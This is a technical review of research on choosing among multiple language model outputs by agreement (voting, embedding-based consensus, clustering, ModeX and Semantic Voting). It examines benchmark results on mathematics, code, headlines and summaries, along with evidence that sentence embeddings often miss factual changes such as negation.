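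Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested Universal Self-Consistency, in which the language model reads all the samples and picks the most consistent one. On MATH500 with Qwen 8B, it scored 88.3 percent at both sizes tested, 4 and 8 samples, while clustering scored 86.7 and 87.8 percent. With Llama 8B, clustering was slightly ahead. As samples were added, the prompts for Universal Self-Consistency soon exceeded the models' limits, so clustering has a clear advantage only when there are many samples.

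The experiments also included self-certainty, which scores each text by how confident the model was in its choice of tokens. With Llama 8B, self-certainty peaked at 55.0 percent with 16 samples and fell to 51.7 percent with 256, which is worse than picking a sample at random. Choosing texts by their agreement with the other samples worked much better.

### Is clustering necessary?

The results above are for clustering, not consensus selection. Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried returning the sample nearest the centroid of the whole set, which is equivalent to consensus selection when the vectors have length 1. For contrast, they tried returning the sample farthest from the centroid. All three rules used whole solutions.

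| Rule | Llama 8B, n = 16 | Llama 8B, n = 256 | Qwen 8B, n = 16 | Qwen 8B, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 52.8 | 52.8 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Largest cluster | 61.9 | 63.9 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Nearest to the centroid | 61.4 | 63.9 | 86.1 | 85.3 |
| Farthest from the centroid | 40.1 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

The authors conclude that clustering adds little over the nearest-sample rule, which is right for Llama 8B but wrong for Qwen 8B. They call the two methods' performance "remarkably similar" for both models and all sample sizes, but with 256 samples from Qwen, clustering gains 5.4 points over a random sample and the nearest-sample rule gains only 0.9. The nearest-sample rule peaks at 86.6 percent with 64 samples and then declines, while clustering keeps improving slightly. The 4.5-point gap is far too large to be explained by random sampling, since clustering's standard deviation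 with 256 samples is about half a point.

The Qwen result should concern anyone planning to use consensus selection, because it suggests that the simple rule can lose most of the available gain. The paper doesn't explain the result, but Qwen's solutions may form a few separate groups, for instance by method of proof or layout, with the overall centroid falling between them. The rule would then pick a text between the groups, as it did in the earlier example with six embeddings on a circle. Clustering would avoid this by ignoring all but one group.

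The farthest-sample rule performs very poorly for both models, and it gets worse as n grows because a larger set contains more extreme outliers. But its poor performance doesn't show that the centre is especially good. For Qwen with 256 samples, choosing the farthest solution loses 9.7 points, while choosing the nearest gains less than one. Solutions far from the rest are often wrong, so avoiding them helps, but among the ordinary solutions, being slightly more central may have little to do with being correct.

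The choice of encoder also affects accuracy. With clustering and 256 samples from Qwen 8B, accuracy on MATH500 was 89.9 percent with the Qwen encoder, 88.4 with a Gemma encoder and 86.2 with Qwen 8B's own internal vectors. No encoder was best for every model. The Gemma encoder was ahead for Llama 8B but 2.2 points behind the Qwen encoder for Llama 70B.

### Programs

Code is a better test of what embeddings can add, because two correct programs rarely match character for character, which makes voting on the text useless. Ontalvilla and colleagues used HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. They extracted the function from each response, embedded it, and ran the chosen function against unit tests.

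With 256 samples, clustering raised accuracy from 66.0 to 70.1 percent for Llama 8B, from 83.5 to 88.1 for Qwen 8B, and from 87.2 to 90.8 for Qwen 32B. Llama 70B rose from 79.9 to 82.1 percent with 64 samples but fell to 80.6 with 256. When Llama 70B's own internal vectors replaced the Qwen encoder, its accuracy kept improving and reached 83.0 percent. Standard deviations are mostly between 1 and 2 points, so the overall gains are believable, but the differences between encoders are too small to rank them reliably.

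On code from Llama 8B, Universal Self-Consistency looked better than clustering when there were only a few samples. It reached 70.0 percent with 8 samples, while clustering needed 64 to reach the same level. With 128 samples, Universal Self-Consistency fell to 67.5 percent, while clustering stayed at about 70.

An encoder reads a program as text, but changing a single character can alter what the program does. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* describes a method that avoids this problem by measuring how differently the programs behave. It merges programs into two clusters according to those differences and returns the medoid of the larger one. Returning the medoid closely resembles consensus selection, except that the distances are based on behavior. The method has no equivalent for prose, which can't be executed.

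### The Radial Consensus Score experiments

The main results below from *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* are for its equal-weight version, which is consensus selection on final answers. The researchers sampled five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters at temperature 1, usually 10 times per question, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The five benchmarks in the main comparison are SciQ and GPQA Diamond (science questions with short free-form answers), simple arithmetic, GSM8K, and multiple-choice formal logic questions.

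The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Voting, N = 10 | Consensus selection, N = 10 | Voting, N = 20 | Consensus selection, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.8 | 51.6 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 57.8 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.3 | 52.0 | 59.1 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
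| Gemma2-9B | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 |

The greedy averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper prints slightly higher averages for four of the models, including 58.3 for Llama3.2-3B.

Consensus selection beats voting for every model at both sample sizes. With 10 samples, the advantage ranges from 1.7 to 7.1 points and is statistically significant in 15 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with greedy decoding, which needs only one generation, consensus selection does worse for three of the five models with 10 samples but better for all five with 20.

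Something was probably wrong with the samples at N = 10. Qwen2.5-7B got 88.3 percent on GSM8K with greedy decoding. With voting, it got 72.4 percent from 5 samples, 52.3 from 10 and 93.1 from 20, and consensus selection showed a similar dip. Yet for 94.6 percent of the questions, at least one of the 10 samples was right. The researchers drew separate samples for each N. They also kept empty and broken outputs, and they say this is why selection can score below greedy decoding. Empty outputs all match one another, so they could win a vote if the right answers were few or written in different ways. This would explain the dip, but the researchers don't report how many outputs were empty.

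The results for different N therefore don't reliably show how much extra samples help. Comparisons between rules at the same N are fairer because they use the same samples, but consensus selection's large advantage at N = 10 may partly reflect differences in how the rules handle broken outputs. On GSM8K, for example, consensus selection with Qwen2.5-3B beat voting by 13 points at N = 10 but lost by about one point at N = 20. Numerical answers can't be paraphrased much, so better recognition of paraphrases is unlikely to explain the 13-point gain.

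At N = 20, nearly all of consensus selection's advantage over voting comes from GPQA. The advantage there ranges from 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 17.1 points for Llama3.1-8B, which scores 18.9 percent with voting and 36.0 percent with consensus selection. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the advantage is less than one point for every model. This fits the paper's explanation that embeddings help when correct answers take many forms.

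One GPQA question, for example, asks for the frequency at which a particle's spin oscillates in a magnetic field, and the answer is γB. Six of Gemma2-9B's ten samples are correct, but all ten strings differ. Some write "gamma*B", others use the Greek letter or typesetting code, and several continue with remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check". Voting therefore produces a ten-way tie, while the centroid falls among the correct answers. Simply cutting off the extra remarks would fix part of the problem without embeddings, since "gamma*B" would then have three votes, more than any other string. Some of the reported advantage might disappear if the answers were cleaned up before voting.

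The GPQA accuracy scores are also lenient. The researchers counted a free-form answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For a question whose reference answer is "Superstring Theory", the wrong answer "quantum field theory" would pass with a score of 0.4 because it shares one word. Consensus selection remained among the best methods at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, but ROUGE-L measures word overlap rather than meaning at any threshold.

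The researchers compared three sentence encoders of increasing size and found nearly the same accuracy with each, apart from a slight drop in formal logic with the largest. This is to be expected with short answers, because any encoder gives identical strings identical vectors, so the choice of encoder can matter only when answers differ.

The paper also tries other weights for the centroid. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to it gives Llama3.2-3B an average of 60.2 percent at N = 10, which beats greedy decoding. But this requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. With Cohere's Command A, used without token probabilities, equal weights average 45.4 percent over four benchmarks, compared with 44.2 percent for voting.

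### Why whole solutions look alike

In both sets of experiments, embedding only the final answer worked better than embedding the whole solution. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* attributes this to embedding collapse, in which long solutions to the same problem share so much material that their vectors are hard to tell apart.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, explain part of the mechanism. An encoder has to combine the vectors for all parts of a text into one, a step called pooling, and they treat the result as roughly an average of the sentence vectors. If a text has k sentences with an average cosine distance of D from each other, the average distance between the pooled vector and the sentences is

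1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences with D = .5, this is about .26. The more varied the sentences are, the less the pooled vector resembles any one of them. Gao and colleagues also prove that mixing vectors this way brings them closer together on average, and that the effect grows with the number of vectors mixed. Real encoders don't average sentences, but when the researchers encoded groups of ten sentences as single texts, the two distances rose together much as the formula predicts, with a rank correlation of .88.

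If a solution's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings, a different final answer can change it very little. Suppose a solution has nine sentences of reasoning and one that states the answer, and any two different sentences have a cosine of .5. If a second solution has identical reasoning but a different answer, the cosine between the two averages is .991. If a third solution gives the same answer as the first but rewords each of the nine reasoning sentences, so that each has a cosine of .9 with the original, its cosine with the first is .984. The solution with the different answer is therefore more similar to the first than the one with the same answer, as measured by cosine.

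Consensus selection uses only the order of the scores, so high cosines aren't harmful in themselves. Gao and colleagues point out that popular encoders differ greatly in how close together they place ordinary sentences but perform about equally well in practice. The problem in the calculation is that the score depends more on the wording of the reasoning than on the answer.

Text length can also affect the scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then to longer extracts of up to 150 words. Over this range, the average cosine similarity between different comments rose from .904 to .968 with DeBERTa, an encoder not trained for sentence similarity. It rose from .452 to .612 with BGE, which is trained for sentence similarity, but stayed between .125 and .151 with mpnet, another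 sentence encoder. With DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments also tended to lie closer to the average direction of all comments. An agreement score from such an encoder could therefore favour longer samples regardless of their content. Neither set of selection experiments tested for this.

*Semantic Self-Consistency* (Knappe, Li and colleagues, 2024) used embeddings of whole solutions in a method called Semantic Consensus Weighting. The method drew ten samples, added up each sample's cosine similarities to the others, then summed these totals for all samples with the same final answer. The answer with the largest sum won. This is a weighted vote, and if the samples all have similar totals, it will nearly always agree with a majority vote. It beat majority voting in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.2 to 13.5 points. The largest gain was for Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions,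 where majority voting was right only 48.9 percent of the time.

Knappe and colleagues also removed numerical results from solutions before embedding them, and accuracy hardly changed. They took this as a sign that a solution with sound reasoning but an arithmetic slip can still help the vote. The result also suggests that the embeddings contained little information about the numbers, which is a problem when the text is chosen by embedding alone. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss small differences and cannot separate solutions that are too similar.

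Semantic Consensus Weighting did badly in the Radial Consensus Score experiments. With ten samples from Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 51.8 percent in arithmetic, against 78.7 for voting. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* describes it as grouping samples by reasoning path, not by final answer. Because almost every reasoning path is unique, this version amounts to consensus selection on whole solutions. Its low score is evidence against that practice, not against the weighted vote that Knappe and colleagues proposed. ModeX, another method that works on whole texts, did no better on these tasks. On SciQ, where the whole output is a short answer, this version of Semantic Consensus Weighting did about as well as consensus selection on final answers.

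Truncation may be another cause, besides embedding collapse. The long solutions could run to 512 tokens, but the encoder cuts off text after 256 word pieces by default, according to its documentation as quoted by luciancap001 in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. If the researchers kept that setting, the encoder never processed the end of many solutions, where the final answer is. Ontalvilla and colleagues used a much larger encoder, and their results for whole solutions were worse than those for final answers but well above the random-sample baseline.

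### From answer keys to factual claims

These experiments provide good evidence that agreement can help select correct answers from a fixed set of samples, at least for small open models on tasks with one right answer. But they measure average accuracy, which combines questions where agreement helps with questions where it hurts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates the two for voting on GSM8K. When most samples were correct, voting was right 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for a random choice. When correct samples were a minority, voting was right 19.3 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for a random choice.

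On harder questions, majority voting can hurt more often than it helps. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it backfired on 56.6 percent of GPQA Diamond problems for one family of small models and on 65.7 percent for another. The researchers also tried using the level of agreement to decide when to trust the vote. This changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points compared with always voting over 64 samples, because higher agreement didn't reliably mean higher accuracy.

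Choosing by agreement may also work unusually well in mathematics, because slips in a long calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers. On factual questions, many samples may share the same mistake, as in the summer example. None of these benchmarks was designed to measure how often that happens in open factual writing, so a gain of 11 points on MATH500 is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a biography or a medical explanation.

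Such texts also contain many claims, some true and some false, so they can't be graded simply as right or wrong. They have no final answer to extract, so a user has to embed the whole text. That option did worse in mathematics, even though every problem had only one correct answer.

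## Experiments on headlines, summaries and free-form answers

Headlines, summaries and free-form answers have no single correct version. Researchers usually grade them by comparing each one with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. The most common measure is ROUGE, which counts the words a generated text shares with its reference.

ROUGE-1 counts single words. Precision is the share of the generated text's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the generated text. The score combines them:

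F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reference headline for the Interpol story in the first section was "interpol asks world govts to make rules for global policing". One of the ten machine-written headlines was "interpol asks members to devise rules for policing". Six of its eight words occur in the ten-word reference, so precision is .75, recall is .60 and F1 is .667, which researchers usually print as 66.7. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words.

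### Headlines from ten models

Kobayashi tested selection by average cosine similarity on Gigaword, a dataset for generating a news article's headline from its first sentence. He trained ten copies of the same network from different random starting points. The table compares average-cosine selection with the alternatives.

| Rule | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten models | 35.57 | 17.48 |
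| Headline with the highest likelihood | 35.04 | 17.37 |
| Exact-match vote | 35.97 | 18.09 |
| Decoding-time ensemble | 36.55 | 18.48 |
| Average cosine, word embeddings | 37.02 | 18.46 |
| Average cosine, word counts | 37.05 | 18.59 |
| Best possible choice | 45.40 | 24.61 |

The decoding-time ensemble runs all ten models together and averages their probabilities for each next word. Consensus selection beat it by about half a point on ROUGE-1 and is simpler because each model runs separately. With word counts, the advantage was statistically significant on every ROUGE measure. Choosing the headline with the highest probability under its own model did worse than choosing at random.

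Consensus selection gained about 1.5 ROUGE-1 points over the average model. Always picking the highest-scoring headline would have gained 9.8, so consensus selection achieved only about 15 percent of the possible improvement. In the Interpol example, it chose a headline that scored 63.2, although two others scored 66.7. It avoided the three headlines about fugitives and legal notices, which scored between 31 and 36. Using 32 models raised the score to about 37.5, and adding more made little difference.

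The outputs of ten separately trained models may differ in more useful ways than ten samples from one model. Kobayashi also tried ten snapshots from a single training run. Selecting among their outputs scored 35.91, which was 1.48 points above the average snapshot but only 0.57 above the snapshot that did best on validation data.

### Shared words instead of embeddings

The clustering method of Ontalvilla and colleagues raised ROUGE-1 on news summaries from 29.2 to 30.0 with Llama 8B but did not raise it with Qwen 32B.

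Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, got somewhat larger gains without embeddings. They compare two texts by Jaccard similarity, the number of items the texts share divided by the number of distinct items in the two texts combined. They calculate it separately for single words, pairs of consecutive words and triples of consecutive words, then add the three results, so identical texts score 3. The headline "interpol asks members to devise rules for policing" scores 1.83 against the same headline with "on" in place of "for", but only 0.59 against "interpol seeks rules for policing at global level". The second score shows the method's weakness, which is that paraphrases score low when they share few words.

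The program then treats the texts as a network, with stronger links between more similar texts. It splits the network in two where the links are weakest and keeps the larger part, if the two parts are separate enough. It repeats this until no good split remains, then returns the text with the greatest total similarity to the others in its group.

Choi and Li compared ModeX with a reward model, a separate model trained to score the quality of texts. Both methods chose from 16 texts. The tests covered summaries of 300 news articles from CNN/DailyMail and answers to 300 mathematics problems from MATH500.

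| Generator and task | Average single text | ModeX | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, summaries (ROUGE-1) | 32.95 | 34.28 | 33.46 |
| Llama 8B, summaries (ROUGE-1) | 33.97 | 35.79 | 35.68 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics (% correct) | 71.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics (% correct) | 38.8 | 49.3 | 63.0 |

Selecting by agreement did better than the reward model on summaries but clearly worse in mathematics, where answers are graded against an answer key. One possible reason is that Choi and Li used a different reward model for each task, and the one for summaries may have been weaker. Another is that ROUGE favours ModeX, because ModeX selects texts by shared words, which is also what ROUGE measures.

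Choi and Li also replaced word overlap with the cosine similarity of Sentence-BERT embeddings. ROUGE-1 on Qwen's summaries fell slightly, from 34.3 to 33.8, while ROUGE-2 rose by 0.2. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 70.7 percent, which is about the accuracy of a single generated text. This fits the earlier evidence that embeddings of whole solutions depend too little on the final answer. The choice between embeddings and word overlap seems to matter much less for summaries.

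### Answers to questions about stories

Mohamed and Hamdi tested the basic procedure, with five samples and no clustering, on NarrativeQA, where the model reads a summary of a story and answers a question about it in its own words. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning (further training) on NarrativeQA's questions and answers.

Mohamed and Hamdi graded the answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn the words of two texts into vectors and measures how closely those vectors match. A synonym can therefore score nearly as high as the same word.

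| Model | Original, one answer | Original, chosen from five | Fine-tuned, one answer | Fine-tuned, chosen from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Base | 82.32 | 84.32 | 83.38 | 86.66 |
| FLAN-T5-Small | 81.73 | 82.79 | 82.75 | 84.45 |
| Pegasus-Large | 72.50 | 72.96 | 85.82 | 87.07 |

Selection improved the score in all six comparisons, by 0.46 to 3.28 points. The 14.57-point gain for Pegasus-Large in the abstract compares the original model giving one answer with the fine-tuned model choosing from five. Fine-tuning accounts for 13.32 of those points and selection for 1.25. Mohamed and Hamdi suggest that Pegasus gained most because its outputs varied more, but selection alone helped the original Pegasus less than any other model.

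The study doesn't compare the method with majority voting, which would be a strong alternative if many of the answers are short. Mohamed and Hamdi also don't report how they decoded the single answers. If they sampled them at random, greedy decoding might have achieved some of the same gain with a fifth of the computation. Both the selection rule and the grading rely on vector similarity, so both could miss a mistake that barely changes the vectors.

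### Training a model on its own agreement

Jiang and colleagues use agreement scores to train the model itself. For each input, their Semantic Voting method works as follows.

1. The model writes 64 responses, and the program discards any that break the required format.
2. The program embeds the rest, clusters them and keeps the largest cluster.
3. Within that cluster, it labels the response with the highest agreement score "preferred" and the one with the lowest "dispreferred".
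4. It trains the model on these pairs by direct preference optimization.

Let P be a response's probability under the model in training and P₀ its probability under the original model. If a is the preferred response and b the dispreferred one, the training increases

log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b))

It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one. The trained model then writes a single answer by greedy decoding, so it doesn't need to generate 64 samples each time.

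Jiang and colleagues trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate German, French, Russian and Spanish into English and to summarize news articles and medical abstracts. They trained the models on the test inputs, but without the reference answers. They compared Semantic Voting with two methods in which the model evaluates its own responses. In self-judging, the model rates its responses on a five-point scale and trains on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. In entropy minimization, it learns to prefer the responses it was most certain of over those it was least certain of.

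Three of the 36 combinations of model and task were excluded because the original model produced no valid answers. In the other 33, Semantic Voting had a higher word-overlap score than self-judging 30 times and than entropy minimization 19 times. But self-judging was sometimes a very weak baseline. On news summaries with Llama 8B, it reduced ROUGE-L from 20.68 to 0.08, while Semantic Voting reached 20.72, almost the same as the score without extra training.

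Some of the larger gains may come from better formatting. The program could grade an answer only if the model put it inside a marked box. Before training, Llama 3B scored 7.2 on news summaries while the smaller Llama 1B scored 16.9, so many of the larger model's outputs were probably unusable. Training on correctly formatted responses would raise such a score even if they were chosen arbitrarily.

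As a control, Jiang and colleagues swapped the two labels in every pair. Models trained on the swapped labels nearly always did worse than before training, so the agreement scores contained information about quality. That information was fairly weak, because when the researchers ranked translations by agreement and by a trained quality model, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only .10 to .24. Ignoring ties, the rankings put two translations in the same order about 55 to 62 percent of the time, where chance would give 50.

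Building the pairs took 0.1 to 5 percent of the time that the two alternatives needed. This time doesn't grow with the size of the language model, so it apparently excludes generating the 64 responses, which all three methods require.

### How training can strengthen a mistake

Suppose 45 of 64 summaries give the wrong year for an event, the others give the right one, and all 64 fall into one cluster because they are otherwise similar. The most central summary will probably contain the wrong year. If the least central one has the right year, the pair trains the model to prefer the wrong year. If both contain the wrong year, the pair doesn't train the model to correct it.

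Repeated rounds could make this worse. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and each round doubles the odds of its most common answer, that answer's share rises to 75, 86 and then 92 percent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that rewarding the most common answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, even if it is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common on harder problems. Reasoning training may add to the risk, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that it makes wrong answers more likely to coincide.

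Experiments in mathematics have found such declines. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training by majority vote eventually collapsed, and accuracy fell substantially on all four mathematics benchmarks. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) tested training on consensus alone and found that accuracy rose early, then fell more than with any other method compared.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether Semantic Voting strengthens repeated errors. Their main method builds its pairs only once, so a feedback loop is less likely to develop than in those experiments. They found that the model's outputs became more alike. For Qwen 7B, the spread of the embeddings shrank by about 20 percent on German translations and 11 percent on news summaries. They consider this unlikely to cause serious problems because people rarely train a model on its own outputs over many rounds. But outputs can converge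 on a mistake as easily as on a correct answer, and measuring their spread doesn't show which has happened.

### What the scores miss

An invented headline for the Interpol story, "interpol asks world govts to make no rules for global policing", states the opposite of the reference but scores 95.2 on ROUGE-1 because it adds only one word. Replacing "interpol" with "europol" in the reference gives 90.0, and so does the harmless change from "govts" to "governments". The accurate machine-written headline scored 66.7.

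One word affects the score even less in a longer text. If a summary and its reference have 50 words each and share 20, ROUGE-1 is 40. Getting a shared name wrong lowers the score to 38, as would replacing a shared word with a synonym. The gains in these experiments are mostly of this size, so they could come from more conventional wording alone, with no fewer false statements.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example about the Apollo 11 mission, in which a false answer would outscore a correct paraphrase. BERTScore handles paraphrases better, but *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) says neither measure can detect factual inconsistencies. According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that more than 30 percent of generated summaries contained made-up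 content, and that ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness to the source.

Two of the summaries Choi and Li present as successes for ModeX contain errors. One, about the origin of life, says that life began 3.8 billion years ago and that complex life evolved 4 billion years ago, which is impossible. A rejected summary of the same article has no such contradiction. The other, about the distances football players ran, correctly gives the leading player's total as 210.5 miles, where a rejected summary has 215. But it appears to credit three players with the 2,172.3 miles their whole team ran. These are only two examples, but they show that a central summary can be wrong about basic facts. Choi and Li acknowledge that their method may reinforce an error most of the texts share.

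### A study that checked facts

None of the researchers above checked headlines, summaries or story answers for factual errors. The quality model that Jiang and colleagues used can give a mistranslation a lower score, but it doesn't score factual errors separately.

In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) checked summaries against their source articles. Their program scores 16 candidate summaries by how well each agrees with 64 others from the same model. It measures agreement using an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. An entailment model should detect a changed name or an added "not" better than cosine similarity does, so the results may overstate how well embedding-based selection would work.

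The table shows scores on CNN/DailyMail from FIZZ, an automatic measure that breaks a summary into small claims and compares them with the article. "Source check" means choosing the summary that scores best on FENICE, a similar measure. In the last column, agreement counts for 75 percent and the source check for 25 percent. The first two rows are averages over three older summarization models.

| How the model wrote the candidates | No selection | Agreement only | Source check only | Both |
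|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, random sampling | 39.4 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| Older models, beam search | 68.4 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3, random sampling | 25.0 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 28.5 |

Agreement alone improved results when the older models sampled at random, worsened them when those models used beam search, which looks for several high-probability texts, and made almost no difference with Llama 3. On XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, it raised the older models' score from 16.9 to 26.2 with random sampling but slightly lowered Llama 3's. Checking the source did better than agreement in every row of the table, though FENICE and FIZZ work in similar ways, which favours source checking here.

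People also rated summaries of 50 articles, with three raters for each. On a five-point scale, average factuality was 4.74 for summaries chosen by agreement alone, 4.79 with no selection and 4.87 for agreement combined with source checking. Raters found the summaries chosen by agreement slightly more informative than those with no selection (4.31 against 4.19). With only 50 articles, differences this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that agreement alone made the summaries more accurate. The human-written references got the lowest factuality rating, 4.57, so even a summary that perfectly matched its reference could still be inaccurate.

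## Tests of whether sentence embeddings register factual differences

Word-overlap scores barely change when one added word reverses the meaning of a headline. Sentence embeddings might be more sensitive to such changes, and consensus selection depends on that sensitivity. Several researchers have tested encoders by altering a fact in a text and measuring how much the embedding changes.

### How encoders learn what counts as similar

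Most current encoders learn by contrastive training. Each training example has an anchor text, a positive (a text that belongs near it, such as a paraphrase) and some negatives, which belong farther away. If s is cosine similarity, A the anchor and P the positive, training reduces

loss = −log( exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) )

The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives D, and τ is a small constant, such as 0.05. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, so the loss is close to 0 when the positive is much nearer to the anchor than the negatives are.

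*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the basic version of this method uses other texts from the same training batch as negatives. These are usually about something else, which makes the task easy. If the positive has a cosine of .80 with the anchor and 15 unrelated texts have a cosine of .20, the positive's share is already 99.99 percent. The encoder then learns almost nothing more from this example, even if it ignores names and dates completely. Adding a "hard negative", a copy of the anchor with one fact changed and a cosine of .95, reduces the positive's share to below 5 percent. Training then has to separate the anchor from the altered copy to reduce the loss.

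Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that contrastive training groups texts by vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. For example, an encoder should place "Sydney" and "Canberra" in the same region because both are plausible answers to a question about Australia's capital. Marín calls the claim a working hypothesis and has no proof that it holds for every encoder.

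A single vector also has to serve many purposes. Someone searching for articles about a drug wants both evidence that it works and evidence that it doesn't, so an encoder for search should place the two close together, but fact-checking requires them to be far apart. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) uses the term "granularity dilemma" for the difficulty of representing fine details in an embedding, and reports that encoders can miss entities and events even in simple cases.

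Truong and colleagues retrained the encoder MPNet to distinguish sentences from their negations, using negated sentences as hard negatives. Before retraining, MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of .81 with a sentence calling it a hoax, but only .78 with one saying there is no doubt that it is real. Afterward, the two similarities were .39 and .85. MPNet's average score on four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2, but its score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and its agreement with human similarity ratings fell slightly.

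### Focus On Facts

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) directly compared changes in wording with changes in fact. A language model wrote two new versions of about 83,000 passages from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises, one that restated the same facts in different words and one that kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact or logical relation. In one altered version, charged particles move past a beryllium surface instead of a magnesium one.

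Adeola then embedded 8,327 passages not used for training, along with the two versions of each, using F2LLM-v2-80M, a small general-purpose model with 80 million parameters. The table gives results before and after Adeola retrained the model with the altered copies as hard negatives.

| | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, passage and restatement | .827 | .982 |
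| Average cosine, passage and altered copy | .992 | .950 |
| Restatement ranked above altered copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |

The original encoder wrongly ranked the altered copy first in 99.58 percent of cases, partly because of length. The restatements averaged 574 words and the passages 116, and longer restatements scored lower. The altered copy led by an average of .22 in the quarter of cases where the restatement was most expanded and .12 in the quarter where it was least expanded, though most restatements in the latter quarter were still much longer than the passages. Samples for one prompt rarely differ this much in length, so the gap would probably be smaller in consensus selection.

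Retraining shifted the gap towards the restatement for 98.5 percent of passages, but the altered copy still ranked first in about 71 percent. The average gap nevertheless favoured the restatement by .033, so the retrained encoder must score the restatement well above the altered copy in some passages and slightly below it in most. A user therefore couldn't rely on it to register a change to any particular fact.

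Retraining also caused new problems. Because the restatements kept every fact, the encoder began to give lower scores to summaries that left facts out. The cosine between one news summary and its article fell from .91 to .45, although experts had rated the summary fully consistent. Shared names could also outweigh false claims. One summary combined real names from an article about Liverpool football club with invented claims, and its cosine rose from .41 to .89. Across 1,600 summaries, the correlation between cosine similarity and experts' consistency ratings fell from .21 to .02.

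In consensus selection, the omission penalty could favour samples that include the same details over a shorter sample that is equally accurate. Adeola didn't have people check the generated versions, so some "restatements" may contain mistakes. The results show how strongly wording can dominate in the one small base encoder Adeola tested, but other encoders may do better.

### Negation and shared wording

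Negating a sentence usually changes only a word or two. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a long sentence about university grants. Adding "very well" to "may be available" produced a cosine similarity of .96 with the original, while negating the sentence produced .98. The version with the opposite meaning was therefore closer to the original than the version that changed only the emphasis.

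Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings register negation, using many sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original sentence was closer to the second sentence or to the negated copy. For pairs that people considered almost equivalent, eight general-purpose encoders placed the second sentence closer about 77 percent of the time. When the second sentence was only roughly equivalent, the negated copy was closer in about half the cases.

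Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that these comparisons mix differences in meaning with differences in wording. Frias measured word overlap by Jaccard similarity, as ModeX does. Natural reversals had an overlap of about .72 with the original sentence, while full restatements had about .06. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases.

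When Frias then compared reversals and restatements with similar word overlap, the result changed sharply, and reversal moved the embedding more than restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. For texts with high overlap, the two best encoders gave a faithful paraphrase a higher cosine than a reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Encoders can therefore register negation, but differences in wording can hide the effect. The evidence is limited because the test used 20 original sentences and one person's labels, and some of the nine encoder configurations were variants of the same model.

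The matched comparison shows whether an encoder can detect factual differences between similarly worded texts, but a user of consensus selection can't match the wording of the samples. A good encoder may separate contradictory samples if they are all worded similarly. When only some share wording, the agreement score will depend partly on which phrases the model happened to repeat.

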